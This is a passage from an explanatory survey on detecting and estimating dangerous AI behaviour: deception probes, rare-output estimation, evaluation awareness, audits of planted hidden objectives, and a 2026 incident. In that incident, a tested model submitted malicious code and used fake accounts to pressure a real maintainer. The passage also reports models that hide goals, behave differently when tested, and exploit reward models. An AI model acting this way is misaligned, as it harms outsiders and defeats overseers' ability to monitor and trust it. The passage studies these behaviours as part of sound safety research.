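Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, took this second approach and obtained the strongest results so far. They collected 163,016 conversations from 28 sources, labelled by whether the model says something it has reason to believe is false. They then tested their probes on AI agents carrying out long computer tasks. Some of the agents also had instructions to pursue a hidden side task. After each step, they added a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compared the probes' scores for the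 answers "yes" and "no".

Their best probes reached AUC-ROCs of 0.987 and 0.980 on two sets of tasks. The best language models that read the agents' actions but not their reasoning scored 0.977 and 0.976 and cost far more to run. The probes kept improving as the training set grew from 3,000 to 153,000 examples. They also did well on most of the models that Cooney and colleagues had trained to keep secrets, so at least part of the earlier failure was due to the probes and their training data.

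However, the researchers used the test episodes themselves to set the thresholds for a 1% false alarm rate, so the detection rates don't show how well a threshold set under one set of conditions works under another. On the second set of tasks, they also had to ask specifically about a hidden side task, because vaguer questions caused false alarms. For models with hidden goals, the probabilities the models assigned to "yes" and "no" were typically as informative as the probes.

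A probe can also miss a hidden goal. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a model to recommend a fictional cloud provider to business customers and to deny doing so. When the instructions described the user as a business customer, the probe caught 94% of the denials with 2% false alarms. When they described the user as on a free plan, the model behaved normally and the probe flagged only 2% of the denials. The researchers suggest that the model may not "believe" it has the goal in that setting. A clean result before deployment could therefore mean only that nothing had activated the goal.

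### Do sparse autoencoders transfer better?

If a sparse autoencoder's features correspond to real concepts, a probe that uses a few of them might avoid learning accidental patterns in the training data. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) tested this idea on 113 classification tasks, mainly with the language model Gemma-2-9B. Eight of the tasks also had test data with a distribution shift, such as prompts in another language or cartoon characters in place of historical figures. Plain logistic regression on the activations generally did better on the shifted data than probes on autoencoder features.

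The features did help the researchers see what had gone wrong. In one task, the probe meant to recognise sentences containing "living room" used a feature for mentions of living rooms, but also one for scientific equipment. The researchers asked a language model to rank the probe's eight features by relevance. Keeping only the top feature raised AUC-ROC on the shifted data by 0.024 in this task and by 0.052 in another, though a third task seemed to need all eight. These gains are small, and getting them requires knowing what the shift will be.

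Google DeepMind's interpretability team also found in 2025 that plain probes generalised better than probes based on sparse autoencoders when detecting harmful requests, and it lowered the priority of its research on these autoencoders.

### After the alarm

A detector prevents harm only if the system has something safer to do when the alarm goes off. Plaut suggests that an agent should ask a person for help or take a cautious fallback action, which may mean doing nothing. The agent may need to do both, because people can be slow to respond. Doing nothing is not always safe, for example when a car is in the middle of a junction.

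In the CoinRun experiments by Plaut and his collaborators, an agent that asked for help handed control to a mentor for the rest of the level. The two simple rules that worked best were to ask when the agent gave none of its possible actions a high probability and to ask at random moments. Asking at random helps because an agent that has missed the coin stays in the level longer and so has more chances to ask. Running past a coin does no harm in itself, but if pursuing the wrong goal were dangerous, the agent might do damage before it asked for help.

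A chatbot can send doubtful requests for a second check. Kramár and colleagues do this with two thresholds on a probe's score. The system accepts prompts below the lower threshold, treats those above the upper one as attacks, and passes the rest to a language model. Passing on about 8% of prompts gave fewer errors than using the probe or the language model alone, though these estimates are very uncertain. The best probe in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) caught 43% of high-stakes conversations at a 1% false-alarm rate, compared with 55% for the best language model. According to that paper, a higher false-alarm rate is acceptable when an alarm only triggers further analysis. But a second check cannot help with a dangerous prompt whose score drifts below the lower threshold, because the language model never receives it.

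Other methods do not need a second model or a person. Stacey and colleagues measured how far each activation lay from the probe's training data and relied more on the model's own probability as the distance grew. On short answers from Llama, this kept the score at 0.57 or higher under every shift in the table, but it did not help with long answers. Ravulapalli and colleagues tried to correct errors by pushing the activations towards the probe's answer when the probe disagreed with the model. Accuracy rose by 17 percentage points on average, but between 3% and 36% of previously correct answers became wrong, depending on the model.

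How many misses are acceptable depends on how much harm each one does. When Kramár and colleagues chose their thresholds, they gave false alarms on ordinary requests ten times the weight of missed attacks, because attacks are rare and blocking ordinary users is a serious problem. That weighting is reasonable when no single missed attack would be a disaster, but catastrophic behaviour changes the calculation. Suppose a system receives ten million requests a day, ten of which could lead to a catastrophe, and the detector has the original scores from the example above. It raises about 100,000 false alarms a day and still misses two or three of the ten dangerous requests. If every score falls by 1, it misses about six. To miss fewer than one dangerous request a year under the original conditions, the operator would have to lower the threshold so far that about two thirds of all harmless requests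 would set off the alarm.

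## Can the probability of a catastrophic output be estimated before one is seen?

A detector that reads activations can only react once a dangerous request arrives. Before release, a developer would like to know how often the model will produce a catastrophic output, even if no test has produced one. Running n tests without a failure only shows that the rate is below about 3/n, and a worst-case proof is infeasible for large language models. *Low probability estimation* is an intermediate approach, meant to estimate how often a model produces a given output when that output is too rare to find by random sampling.

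### A model, a distribution and a detector

The task involves a model M, an input distribution D and a catastrophe detector C. D is an exact rule for generating inputs at random. C looks at the model's output M(x) and returns 1 if it would be catastrophic and 0 if not. The aim is to estimate

p = P(C(M(x)) = 1), where x comes from D.

The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* gives the example of an AI engineering assistant that receives project descriptions and must never suggest something like a doomsday device. (The Center is a research organisation that works on the theory of AI alignment.)

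Very small values of p matter because a popular system handles far more inputs than anyone can test, and a shift can make rare inputs common. A failure rate of 10⁻¹² under D could rise to 10⁻⁶ if the inputs that cause failures became a million times as common.

As with ordinary tests, the input distribution D must give some probability to every input that might matter. If D makes all texts of a given length equally likely, each 100-token prompt from a 50,000-token vocabulary has a probability of about 10⁻⁴⁷⁰, and an estimator would need that much precision to detect a failure on a single prompt. The Alignment Research Center suggests narrower choices, such as training data with added noise, or the inputs that a red team (people or AI systems that search for failures) might generate. With a red team, the estimate measures the team's chance of finding a catastrophic input, which may be tiny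 but above zero even if the team has never found one. The estimate does not cover any input the system will meet that the team could never have generated.

Nobody yet knows how to build a good enough C. The Center's default plan is to have a weaker, trusted model judge the stronger model's output. The weaker model would get more time, could question the stronger one and run experiments, and would flag anything it did not understand. It could still be useful if it caught only one catastrophe in a thousand, because the estimate would be a thousand times too low but not zero. A type of catastrophe that C can never recognise is a more serious problem, because a capable model that knew of it could cause harm without affecting the estimate.

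False alarms also limit how small a risk the estimate can detect. If C wrongly flags a harmless output once in a billion inputs, the estimate will be about 10⁻⁹ even for a safe model, and a real risk of 10⁻¹² will go undetected. The Center still considers the estimation methods more likely to fail than the search for a useful definition of catastrophe, and has concentrated on the methods.

### Searching for failures and reweighting them

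*Importance sampling* draws inputs from a different distribution, q, that makes the rare output more common, and then corrects for the change:

p = average over x from q of [D(x)/q(x)] · C(M(x)).

For example, a model might fail only when a prompt contains two particular words, each of which appears independently in one prompt in 10,000. The true failure rate is then 10⁻⁸. If the sampling distribution q includes each word independently half the time, a quarter of the sampled prompts cause a failure. Each failure has a weight of (0.0001/0.5)², or 4 × 10⁻⁸, so the weighted average over all samples matches the true rate of 10⁻⁸. A few dozen samples are enough for a rough estimate, whereas ordinary sampling would need hundreds of millions. But someone has to find the two words first, and if the search misses them, the estimate will probably be zero.

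In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tested two versions of this method on transformers with one, two and four layers. They used a particular next token as a stand-in for a catastrophic output, such as an unusual word after a string of random Python code. For each of eight input distributions, they chose up to 256 target tokens with true probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. They measured these probabilities by running each model on 4.3 billion inputs, but allowed each version of the method only about 65,000 runs.

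The first version of importance sampling uses gradients to find which tokens raise the target's score and samples those tokens more often, treating each position separately. The second takes a random walk through possible texts, changing one token at a time and favouring changes that raise the target's score. This lets it find tokens that raise the score only in combination.

### Extrapolating from activations

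The probability of some failures is easy to estimate even though an input that causes them is almost impossible to find. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that hashes its input with SHA-256, which produces a scrambled string of 256 bits. Finding an input that produces a chosen string is infeasible, but the string's probability is about 2⁻²⁵⁶ because the outputs behave as if they were random.

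*Activation extrapolation* tries to estimate the probability of a rare output without finding an input that produces it. It runs the model on ordinary inputs, fits a distribution to the activations, and calculates how much of that distribution would produce the rare output.

Wu and Hilton's main method takes each activation vector from just before the model chooses a token, splits it into two uncorrelated parts, and combines the first part from one input with the second part from another. Doing this with 65,000 inputs gives about 4.3 billion artificial activations, and the estimate is the share of them that produce the target token. A simpler method assumes that the gap between the target's score and the highest score follows a normal distribution.

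The table shows the typical factor by which each method was wrong, calculated from the average squared error of the logarithm.

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single guess for all tokens | 13 | 14 | 14 |
| Normal distribution fitted to the gap | 11 | 12 | 12 |
| Recombined activations | 7 | 9 | 9 |
| Importance sampling, positions separate | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 6 | 6 | 5 |

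Importance sampling did best, and the random walk was better on the largest model, probably because larger models respond more to combinations of tokens. But its accuracy varied a lot. On the four-layer model, it was typically wrong by a factor of less than 3 for one input distribution and more than 10 for another. The figures also somewhat overstate accuracy, because Wu and Hilton first adjusted every method's estimates with a formula fitted to known true probabilities, which a developer trying to predict a real catastrophe would not have.

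Recombining activations assumes that the two parts are independent, which is a stronger condition than being uncorrelated. With many more samples, the method stopped improving while it was still worse than importance sampling, so the error came from the assumption. The Alignment Research Center illustrates how much independence can matter with a hypothetical detector that flags an action only if 20 features are active at once, each of which is active on 1% of inputs. The probability of a flag is 10⁻⁴⁰ if the features are independent, but 1% if a single cause activates all 20.

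The main reason to continue with activation extrapolation is that developers could use it in training to reduce the risk from inputs that nobody has found. Developers can train a model to lower the estimated probability of a bad output, but if the estimate comes from importance sampling, this amounts to finding bad inputs and training on them, which they already do.

### Reaching a rare output in stages

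*Multilevel splitting* breaks one very unlikely event into a series of fairly likely ones. If s is a score that reaches the top level L_K when the rare output occurs, then

P(s ≥ L_K) = P(s ≥ L₁) · P(s ≥ L₂ | s ≥ L₁) · … · P(s ≥ L_K | s ≥ L_{K−1}).

If the levels are chosen so that half the cases at each level reach the next, each step involves only an event with probability 1/2, and 27 levels correspond to a probability of about 7 × 10⁻⁹.

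Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, applied this to the activations of Wu and Hilton's three models. Their score is the target token's score minus the highest score of any other token, so the event occurs when this difference reaches zero. The method starts with a population of activations, discards those scoring below the first level and copies the rest. It then moves each copy in small random steps, rejecting any step that takes it back below the level, and repeats this at the next level. A distribution fitted to ordinary activations guides the steps, so the activations stay reasonably realistic.

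The estimates were centred closer to the truth than those from earlier methods. Importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens, and recombined activations gave estimates that were too high. However, the errors for individual tokens varied more than with recombined activations. Which method is better depends on how serious each kind of mistake is. When Parulekar and Liu penalised underestimates much more heavily than overestimates, recombined activations did better because they tend to overestimate. Penalising underestimates more heavily may be right for catastrophic outputs, provided the estimates are not so high that safe models fail too.

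Some of the activations that multilevel splitting reaches may not correspond to any text. The fitted distribution can also be wrong in the rare region that matters, which caused some severe underestimates. Parulekar and Liu therefore present the method as a diagnostic, not a certificate. Its estimates are hard to check at these probabilities. A token with a probability of 10⁻⁹ appears only about four times in 4.3 billion samples, so the "true" value has a standard error of about 48%.

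These experiments all use independently chosen input tokens, unlike real prompts, and a single output token. Parulekar and Liu describe work by Angell and colleagues that estimates the chance of a harmful full answer to one fixed prompt. Their method alters the model's activations to make harmful answers more common, then reweights the results.

### Forecasts from the riskiest test prompts

A chatbot usually chooses its words partly at random, so a prompt that it refused in testing might succeed on another attempt. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use this randomness to get more information from each test. They define a prompt's *elicitation probability* as the chance that the model's answer to it shows a particular behaviour. A prompt with an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁴ will probably look harmless if a tester tries it once, but it is much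 more worrying than one with 10⁻¹².

The researchers convert each elicitation probability p to a score,

ψ = −log(−log p),

and assume that, for the highest scores,

log(share of prompts that score above ψ) ≈ aψ + b.

They fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test set and extend the line. *Extreme value theory*, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in large samples, gives some reasons to expect such a line.

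Suppose that one test prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability above 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has a probability above 10⁻⁴. The base-10 logarithm of the probability has shrunk in magnitude by a third, from −6 to −4. If this trend continues, the magnitude will shrink by another third with each tenfold increase in the number of prompts. One prompt in 10,000 should have an elicitation probability above about 0.002, and one in 100,000 above about 0.017. A user with 100,000 such prompts would probably have one that elicits a harmful answer about once in 60 attempts, although the tests may not have produced any harmful answers.

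Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both. They mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence or keyword, because a single run of the model gives it exactly. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. Some errors were very large, and the average was 1.7 orders of magnitude.

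The method forecasts only the effect of more prompts of the same kind. Jones and colleagues assume that test and deployment prompts come from the same distribution and that attackers do not adapt to the model.

### Changing the model to suit the forecast

In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026), the same forecasts were too low for all eleven language models tested on real user prompts marked as toxic. The models had 270 million to 32 billion parameters, and the behaviour being forecast was starting an answer with an offensive word. One explanation for such errors is that the riskiest prompts in use are of a rare kind that the test set happens to lack, so the line describes only the common kinds. If a model's scores on common prompts are a poor guide to its scores on rare ones, a better formula cannot fix the errors.

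Schwarzer and Niekum therefore change the model. During fine-tuning, they repeatedly split a large collection of prompts at random into a small test set and a large "deployment" set. They make the forecast from the test set, measure its error on the deployment set, and adjust the model's weights to reduce that error. Without a safeguard, this training can make the model riskier, because higher risk can make the forecast more accurate. In one such experiment, the squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of a failure rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5. Their main method therefore ignores any adjustment that would reduce the error by raising a prompt's risk.

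The main language-model experiment used the small model Qwen3-0.6B, which had to keep a password secret. About 0.3% of the prompts were attacks optimised by computer, so a test set of 44 prompts usually contained none, while a deployment set of 891 usually contained at least one. On passwords held back from training, the method reduced the squared forecast error about 60-fold. Correcting the forecast without changing the model, or training the model simply to leak less, reduced it less than 6-fold. In a maze task with rare traps, however, the method reduced the error 14-fold and ordinary training for higher reward did about as well. A gentler version of the method reduced the error 3.2-fold on the toxic prompts.

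The researchers also tested a shift between the two sets by drawing test prompts only from the mildest family of attacks and deployment prompts from the other families. This raised the squared error before training from 3.1 to 13.8. Training with the same division then reduced this error 59-fold. But the training needs samples from the deployment families, so it helps only with shifts that developers can anticipate. Schwarzer and Niekum also prove that when the number of inputs is large enough, two distributions can be extremely similar by standard measures and still differ by any amount in their worst cases.

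Training against a risk score can also make the score misleading. The score in the password game covered only the first token of the reply, so a model could have learned to leak the password later. The researchers checked this on models with 4 billion parameters by sampling 8,064 longer replies from each. The original model leaked the password in 388 replies, 170 of them only after the first token, while the trained model leaked it in none.

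### Estimates without running the model

The methods described so far all run at least part of the model on many samples. *Cumulant propagation* instead starts from a formula for the input distribution and calculates how each layer changes that distribution.

Take a single neuron that outputs ReLU(z), where z has a normal (Gaussian) distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. If Φ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below a given value, and φ is its density, then

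mean of output = μ·Φ(μ/σ) + σ·φ(μ/σ),

mean of squared output = (μ² + σ²)·Φ(μ/σ) + μσ·φ(μ/σ).

If z = x₁ + x₂, where both inputs are independent standard normal variables, then z has mean μ = 0 and variance σ² = 2. The mean output is √2 × 0.399 ≈ 0.56 and the mean squared output is 1, so the output variance is 1 − 0.56² ≈ 0.68. The calculation is exact and doesn't require running the neuron on any input.

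A layer has many neurons, so the method also tracks the covariance between each pair, which measures how much they vary together. If the means form a vector μ and the covariances a matrix Σ, multiplying by a weight matrix W turns them into Wμ and WΣWᵀ. Each ReLU then changes the mean and variance as above. To a good approximation, it also multiplies the covariance of neurons i and j by Φ(μᵢ/σᵢ)·Φ(μⱼ/σⱼ), the product of their probabilities of being on. The next layer starts from the resulting means and covariances.

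The outputs of a ReLU are not normally distributed, so treating them as normal introduces an error. Higher *cumulants* correct for this. The first cumulants are the means and the second are the covariances. The third cumulants measure how lopsided the distribution is. For a normal distribution, all cumulants from the third upwards are zero.

The correction matters most for rare outputs. Consider again the small network

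y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂),

now with standard normal inputs, and ask how often y exceeds 6. Its mean is 1.13 and its variance is 1.36. A normal distribution with these values gives a probability of 0.000015, but the true probability is 0.00136, about 90 times higher. Adding a correction for the third cumulant raises the estimate to 0.00023, which is still about six times too low. Tracking more cumulants can improve the estimate but takes more computation.

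In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026), the Alignment Research Center compares this method with random sampling. An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a network made only of weighted sums and simple functions such as ReLU. "Random" means that its weights have their random starting values, before any training. In a network with n neurons per layer, one run takes about n² operations. Reaching a mean squared error of ε² takes about 1/ε² runs, so the cost of sampling is of order

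n²/ε².

The best version of cumulant propagation has a cost of order

n/ε²,

which is lower by a factor of n. The proof covers networks of fixed depth whose activation functions are polynomials, and it requires ε² to be no larger than about 1/n².

In experiments with ReLU networks 256 neurons wide, the method's mean squared error was about 1,000 times lower than sampling's for the same number of operations when the networks had two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times lower when they had four. With eight hidden layers, the most detailed version of the method did worse than sampling.

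Wu and colleagues also used cumulant propagation to estimate how often an internal value exceeds a high threshold in a network with four hidden layers. With the same amount of computation, sampling could use 5,695 inputs, so it could hardly detect probabilities below 1 in 5,695. Cumulant propagation had a relative error of less than 30% at probabilities 100 times smaller than that. It remained better than the alternatives down to probabilities nearly 10,000 times smaller, below which it was no better than guessing zero.

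### From random networks to trained ones

These results come from networks very different from a deployed language model, which has trained weights, many layers and text as input. Even for random networks, the method's error grows with depth, while sampling's error does not. The method's advantage over sampling also shrinks when the researchers measure running time instead of the number of operations, because the current code is inefficient.

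The Alignment Research Center makes a much broader conjecture, the *matching sampling principle*. According to the talk *Low probability estimation*, the conjecture is that a "mechanistic" method, which reasons from a network's structure, can estimate anything that random sampling can, at least as well. Wu and colleagues add the condition that the method must also have information about how training or some other process selected the weights. Their intuition is that choosing deliberately what to check should never be worse than checking blindly. They call the conjecture bold because it implies that one could estimate how often one chess program beats another without having them play. They do not know whether it is true even for very deep random networks.

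A logic puzzle shows why the history of the weights matters. Take a formula made of clauses such as "x₁ is true, or x₃ is false, or x₄ is true". A random assignment of true and false satisfies a clause with three different variables with probability 7/8. If one treats the clauses as independent, it satisfies a formula of m clauses with probability

(7/8)ᵐ.

For one formula with three clauses, the Alignment Research Center counts 20 satisfying assignments out of 32, or 62.5%. Treating the clauses as independent gives an estimate of 67%. This method is reasonable for a randomly chosen formula, but it can be badly wrong if someone chose the formula because many assignments satisfy it. A trained network's weights are also selected rather than random, so treating them as random would give a terrible estimate of the network's chance of catastrophe.

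Wu and colleagues suggest dividing trained weights into a structured part, which training selected, and a random part. The research note *Mechanistic Probability Estimation* describes a possible way to get information about the structured part. A second process would run alongside training and build an "advice string", a record of useful facts about the network. This process could use as much compute as training does. A developer who has only the finished weights could not run it.

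Tracking activations one layer at a time also loses information. The Alignment Research Center describes a network whose first layer computes a complicated yes-or-no function of the input, and whose second layer computes the same function and checks that the answers match. They always do, so the network always outputs 1. But a method that cannot analyze the function treats the two answers as independent coin flips and estimates a 50% probability that the network outputs 1. A good estimator would have to detect that both layers do the same calculation.

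No method can be accurate for every network, because the general problem is computationally intractable. The Center hopes this will not matter, because if a model sometimes chooses to cause harm, something in its weights or training must lead it to do so. An estimator that used that information might detect the risk without measuring it precisely.

The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* sets out a plan to train models until their estimated rate of catastrophe is acceptably small. Ordinary training may never encounter a very rare dangerous event, but an estimate calculated from the weights could account for it. So far, Wu and colleagues have only used weight-based estimates to train a tiny network to imitate another, and it learned slightly less efficiently than with ordinary training. The plan also requires an estimator that is hard to fool, because training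 can lower the estimate without making the model safer, by moving the danger to where the estimator overlooks it.

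## Can inspection reveal behaviour that a model does not show in tests?

Estimates based on test inputs assume that a model would treat the same inputs the same way in deployment. This assumption can fail if the model has *evaluation awareness*, an internal or stated recognition that it is being tested. The model can then detect the shift from testing to deployment, for example because a test scenario is implausibly neat or names a company that does not exist.

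Suppose that a model recognises the test in a share a of the runs, and that it fails at rate f₁ in those runs and at rate f₀ in the others. The tester then sees

observed failure rate = a·f₁ + (1 − a)·f₀,

although f₀ is the rate that matters in use. By the rule for tests without failures, 300 clean runs would normally put the rate below about 1%. But if the model always behaves well when it recognises a test, and does so in 80% of the runs, only 60 runs are informative and the bound rises to 5%. If it recognises every test, there is no bound at all.

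A model that recognises a test can also behave worse in it than it would in deployment. If it believes it is in a harmless simulation, it may do things that it would not do to real people.

### Recognition in activations and in words

Testers can search a model's answers and written reasoning for remarks about being tested, but a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) compared the two kinds of evidence in six open-weight models with 7 to 49 billion parameters.

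They began with 16 pairs of prompts. Both prompts in a pair set the same task, but one presents it as coming from a real user and the other as coming from an evaluator. If h(x) is the activation at the last token of prompt x, the direction that separates the two versions is

v = average over pairs of [h(user version) − h(evaluator version)].

A low score along this direction means that a prompt looks like a test. The researchers scored 100 messages from real chatbot users and 100 prompts from MASK, a test of honesty. At the best layer of each model, the scores separated the two sets with an AUC-ROC above 0.7.

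That is a fairly weak signal, and it applies only to the best layer. In some layers of the two Olmo models, the AUC-ROC was below 0.5. In Nemotron, the largest model, it was about 0.8 in the first few layers and close to chance in all the later ones, so the probe may have been detecting the wording of the prompts rather than any conclusion about the situation. Benchmark questions also differ from users' messages in topic, style and length, but Heidari and colleagues think these differences are unlikely to explain the result, because the pairs that define v match in all three.

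Next, they sampled 3,000 answers to MASK prompts from each model and had GPT-5.4 grade them from 0 (no sign of awareness) to 3 (the model adapts its behaviour to the test). At least 93.9% of each model's answers scored 0, and no more than 0.2% scored 2 or 3. They had instructed the grader to choose the lower grade when in doubt.

The internal score barely predicted which prompts would lead a model to mention a test. Its rank correlation with these mentions never exceeded 0.19, and for four of the six models a random direction did at least as well. The models mentioned tests so rarely that a strong correlation would have been hard to find. Still, a tester who relied on what these models write would conclude that they hardly ever notice a test, and the activations give some reason to doubt that.

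Some of the signal arises before safety training. The Olmo developers have released versions of the model from several stages of training, and the version trained only to predict text already separated the two kinds of prompt. Its training text, much of it from the internet, presumably included many benchmark questions. Fine-tuning on example answers sharpened the distinction, and later training barely changed the direction.

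### Steering a model away from the test

Once researchers have such a direction, they can add it to the model's activations while the model works, which is called *steering*:

h_steered = h + c·v̂,

where v̂ is v scaled to length 1 and c sets the strength. Heidari and colleagues steered four of the models. Pushing towards the evaluator side raised the average grade by about 0.2 in the larger Olmo model, 0.7 in the smaller one and 1.5 in Qwen3-8B. Qwen3-32B responded erratically and sometimes returned nothing. So the direction can affect what a model writes about tests, at least in three of the models. The experiment did not measure whether the models behaved any worse when steered the other way.

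To learn how a model would behave in use, developers steer it towards acting as if real users were talking to it and then repeat their safety tests. Tim Hua and colleagues tried this in 2025 on a model they had trained to have a known hidden behaviour. The model wrote Python code with type hints (notes on what kind of data each variable holds) more often when the prompt contained signs of a test. Steering made it write code as it did in deployment, even when the sign of a test was clear. They took the steering direction from the model before this training, which is encouraging because a developer will not usually know what a model does differently when unobserved. But type hints are harmless, and the model had learned to associate them with tests from documents that stated the link explicitly.

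Companies now do something similar before release and describe it in system cards, the reports they publish alongside new models. In the 2025 card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic reported that suppressing internal signs of test recognition made misbehaviour somewhat more common in some of its tests. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* says that model's awareness made it hard to tell whether it was well aligned or only behaving well because it was being tested. The online summary *Evaluation Awareness* reports on Claude Mythos Preview, which was released to selected organisations in April 2026. Internal analysis suggested that the model privately considered it might be in a test in about 29% of transcripts from the main set of behavioural tests. Yalvaçer's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* reports that Anthropic again suppressed these internal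 signs to see whether behaviour changed.

The usual objection is that steering changes more than its target. Let w be a direction of length 1 that represents something else, such as how dangerous a request is. After steering, the reading along w is

w·(h + c·v̂) = w·h + c·(w·v̂).

Steering a model along one direction leaves its reading along another unchanged only if the two directions are exactly perpendicular. If their cosine similarity is 0.1, steering with a strength of 20 moves the other reading by 2, which could be a lot if that reading normally varies by about 1. A steered model might therefore comply with a harmful request because the request now seems less dangerous to it, rather than because it no longer suspects a test.

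Steering the model in random directions of the same strength shows how much misbehaviour comes simply from disturbing it. This cannot rule out side effects specific to the chosen direction. For example, the direction from "evaluator" to "real user" may also make the model more obliging, an effect that random directions would not reproduce.

Good behaviour under steering is also ambiguous. The model may still represent the test in another way that the steering left intact, or the steering may have damaged the model too much for it to carry out a complicated harmful plan. It makes sense to treat misbehaviour under steering as a lead, and to look for an ordinary prompt that produces the same behaviour without steering.

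### Audits with a known answer

Steering helps when the tester already has a scenario in which the model might misbehave. An auditor who does not know what is wrong with a model faces a harder search. To measure how well auditors do, researchers plant an objective or a habit in a model and ask people to find it without telling them what it is.

Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known exercise of this kind in 2025. They trained a model to exploit mistakes in reward models, the networks that score answers during training. The training used invented documents about 52 such mistakes, one of which was giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, whatever the dish. The model learned to exploit even some mistakes that it had encountered only in these documents. Four teams then had three days to work out what was wrong with it.

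| Access | Teams | Found the objective |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and training data | 3 | 3 |
| Conversation only | 1 | 0 |

The successful teams used sparse autoencoders, unusual prompts and searches of the training data. Access to the weights and training data seems to have helped, but only one team lacked it, and the other three had both. The experiment therefore did not test how well a team could do with the weights alone. Anthropic later gave the same problem to an AI agent that could talk to the model and use interpretability tools. The agent found the objective in 13% of single attempts, and in 42% when another agent combined the findings of many investigations.

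*AuditBench*, which Abhay Sheshadri and colleagues published in 2026, tests auditing on a larger scale. It consists of 56 models with 14 kinds of planted behaviour, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty, which the models do not disclose when asked. An AI agent investigates each model with different sets of tools. The most effective tools used another model to generate many varied prompts for the model under investigation, and needed no access to its internals. Some tools produced useful evidence when tested separately but did not help the agent much, because it used them too little or misread the results. Access to internals, which seemed to give a clear advantage in the test with four human teams, therefore did not give this agent the same advantage.

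Success also depended on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Models that learned it from documents describing it were easier to audit than models that learned it from example conversations, and extra training against confessing made auditing harder still. An audit method that works on one kind of planted behaviour may therefore fail on another, or on behaviour that nobody planted.

Planted behaviour is probably easier to find than behaviour that arises naturally, because planting it usually involves a short burst of training on a narrow subject. Julian Minder and colleagues showed in 2025 that such training leaves obvious traces in a model's activations. Comparing the activations before and after training, on the first few words of unrelated text, was enough to reveal the subject. Mixing ordinary text into the training weakened the traces. Unwanted behaviour that develops over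 months of varied training has no such clear starting point for comparison, and it may have no short description for an auditor to find. But a deliberate attacker could hide planted behaviour better than these researchers did, and cryptography may allow triggers that no practical audit can detect.

### A test that reached real people

In a case from July 2026, the behaviour was not planted. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was measuring how well models could break into simulated networks. It ran the tests with access to the open internet and some safety filters off, conditions that its *Incident Report* calls "deliberately permissive". One of the models was Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released in June.

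In the most serious run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press its maintainer, who had nothing to do with the test, into accepting it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in ways that affected real people or organisations. In some exercises, the instructions mistakenly put the network needed for the intended solution off limits. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 tried the forbidden route in 7 of 10 such runs.

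Earlier tests had given a partial warning. In the system card for Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 behaved roughly as well as Claude Opus 4.8, slightly worse than Mythos Preview and better than all other earlier Claude models. The card also reported that Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goal and that, according to interpretability analyses, it was aware at the time that these actions were transgressive. It showed significant evaluation awareness too, some of which the model did not put into words.

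So internal analysis had pointed to the right kind of problem before release, but not to how serious it could become. In September, Anthropic wrote about a separate incident in which Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public code library. It acknowledged that its pre-release auditing "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". Anthropic had never tested the model on a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution, so there were no activations from such a situation to inspect.

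### What did the model believe?

During the incident, Mythos 5 called the people it was targeting "personas". If it believed they were characters in the exercise, the failure might be a factual mistake. In August, AISI's researchers did not yet know how far the model had believed this, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

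Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, therefore replayed the run for AISI. Long tasks produce more text than a model can process at once, so the system periodically replaces the history with a summary. They took the summary from just before the model submitted the malicious code and added up to 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. They then let the model continue in a simulation with no internet access. Separately, they asked it whether the attack was in scope and would harm anyone.

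After about four added statements, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that attacking would be harmful and out of scope. But with all 16 statements, it continued the attack in all 25 replays. When the researchers also added a section that told it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25.

The replays show that the model could draw the right conclusion from the information it had, but that this conclusion did not control what it did. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that its safety training may have generalised better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks. If so, asking a model what it would do gives little evidence of what it will do in the middle of such a task. The size of the gap between what models say and what they do depends on the question. Most of the other models tested also attacked while saying that a real person would be harmed, but when the question was only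 whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear only in Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

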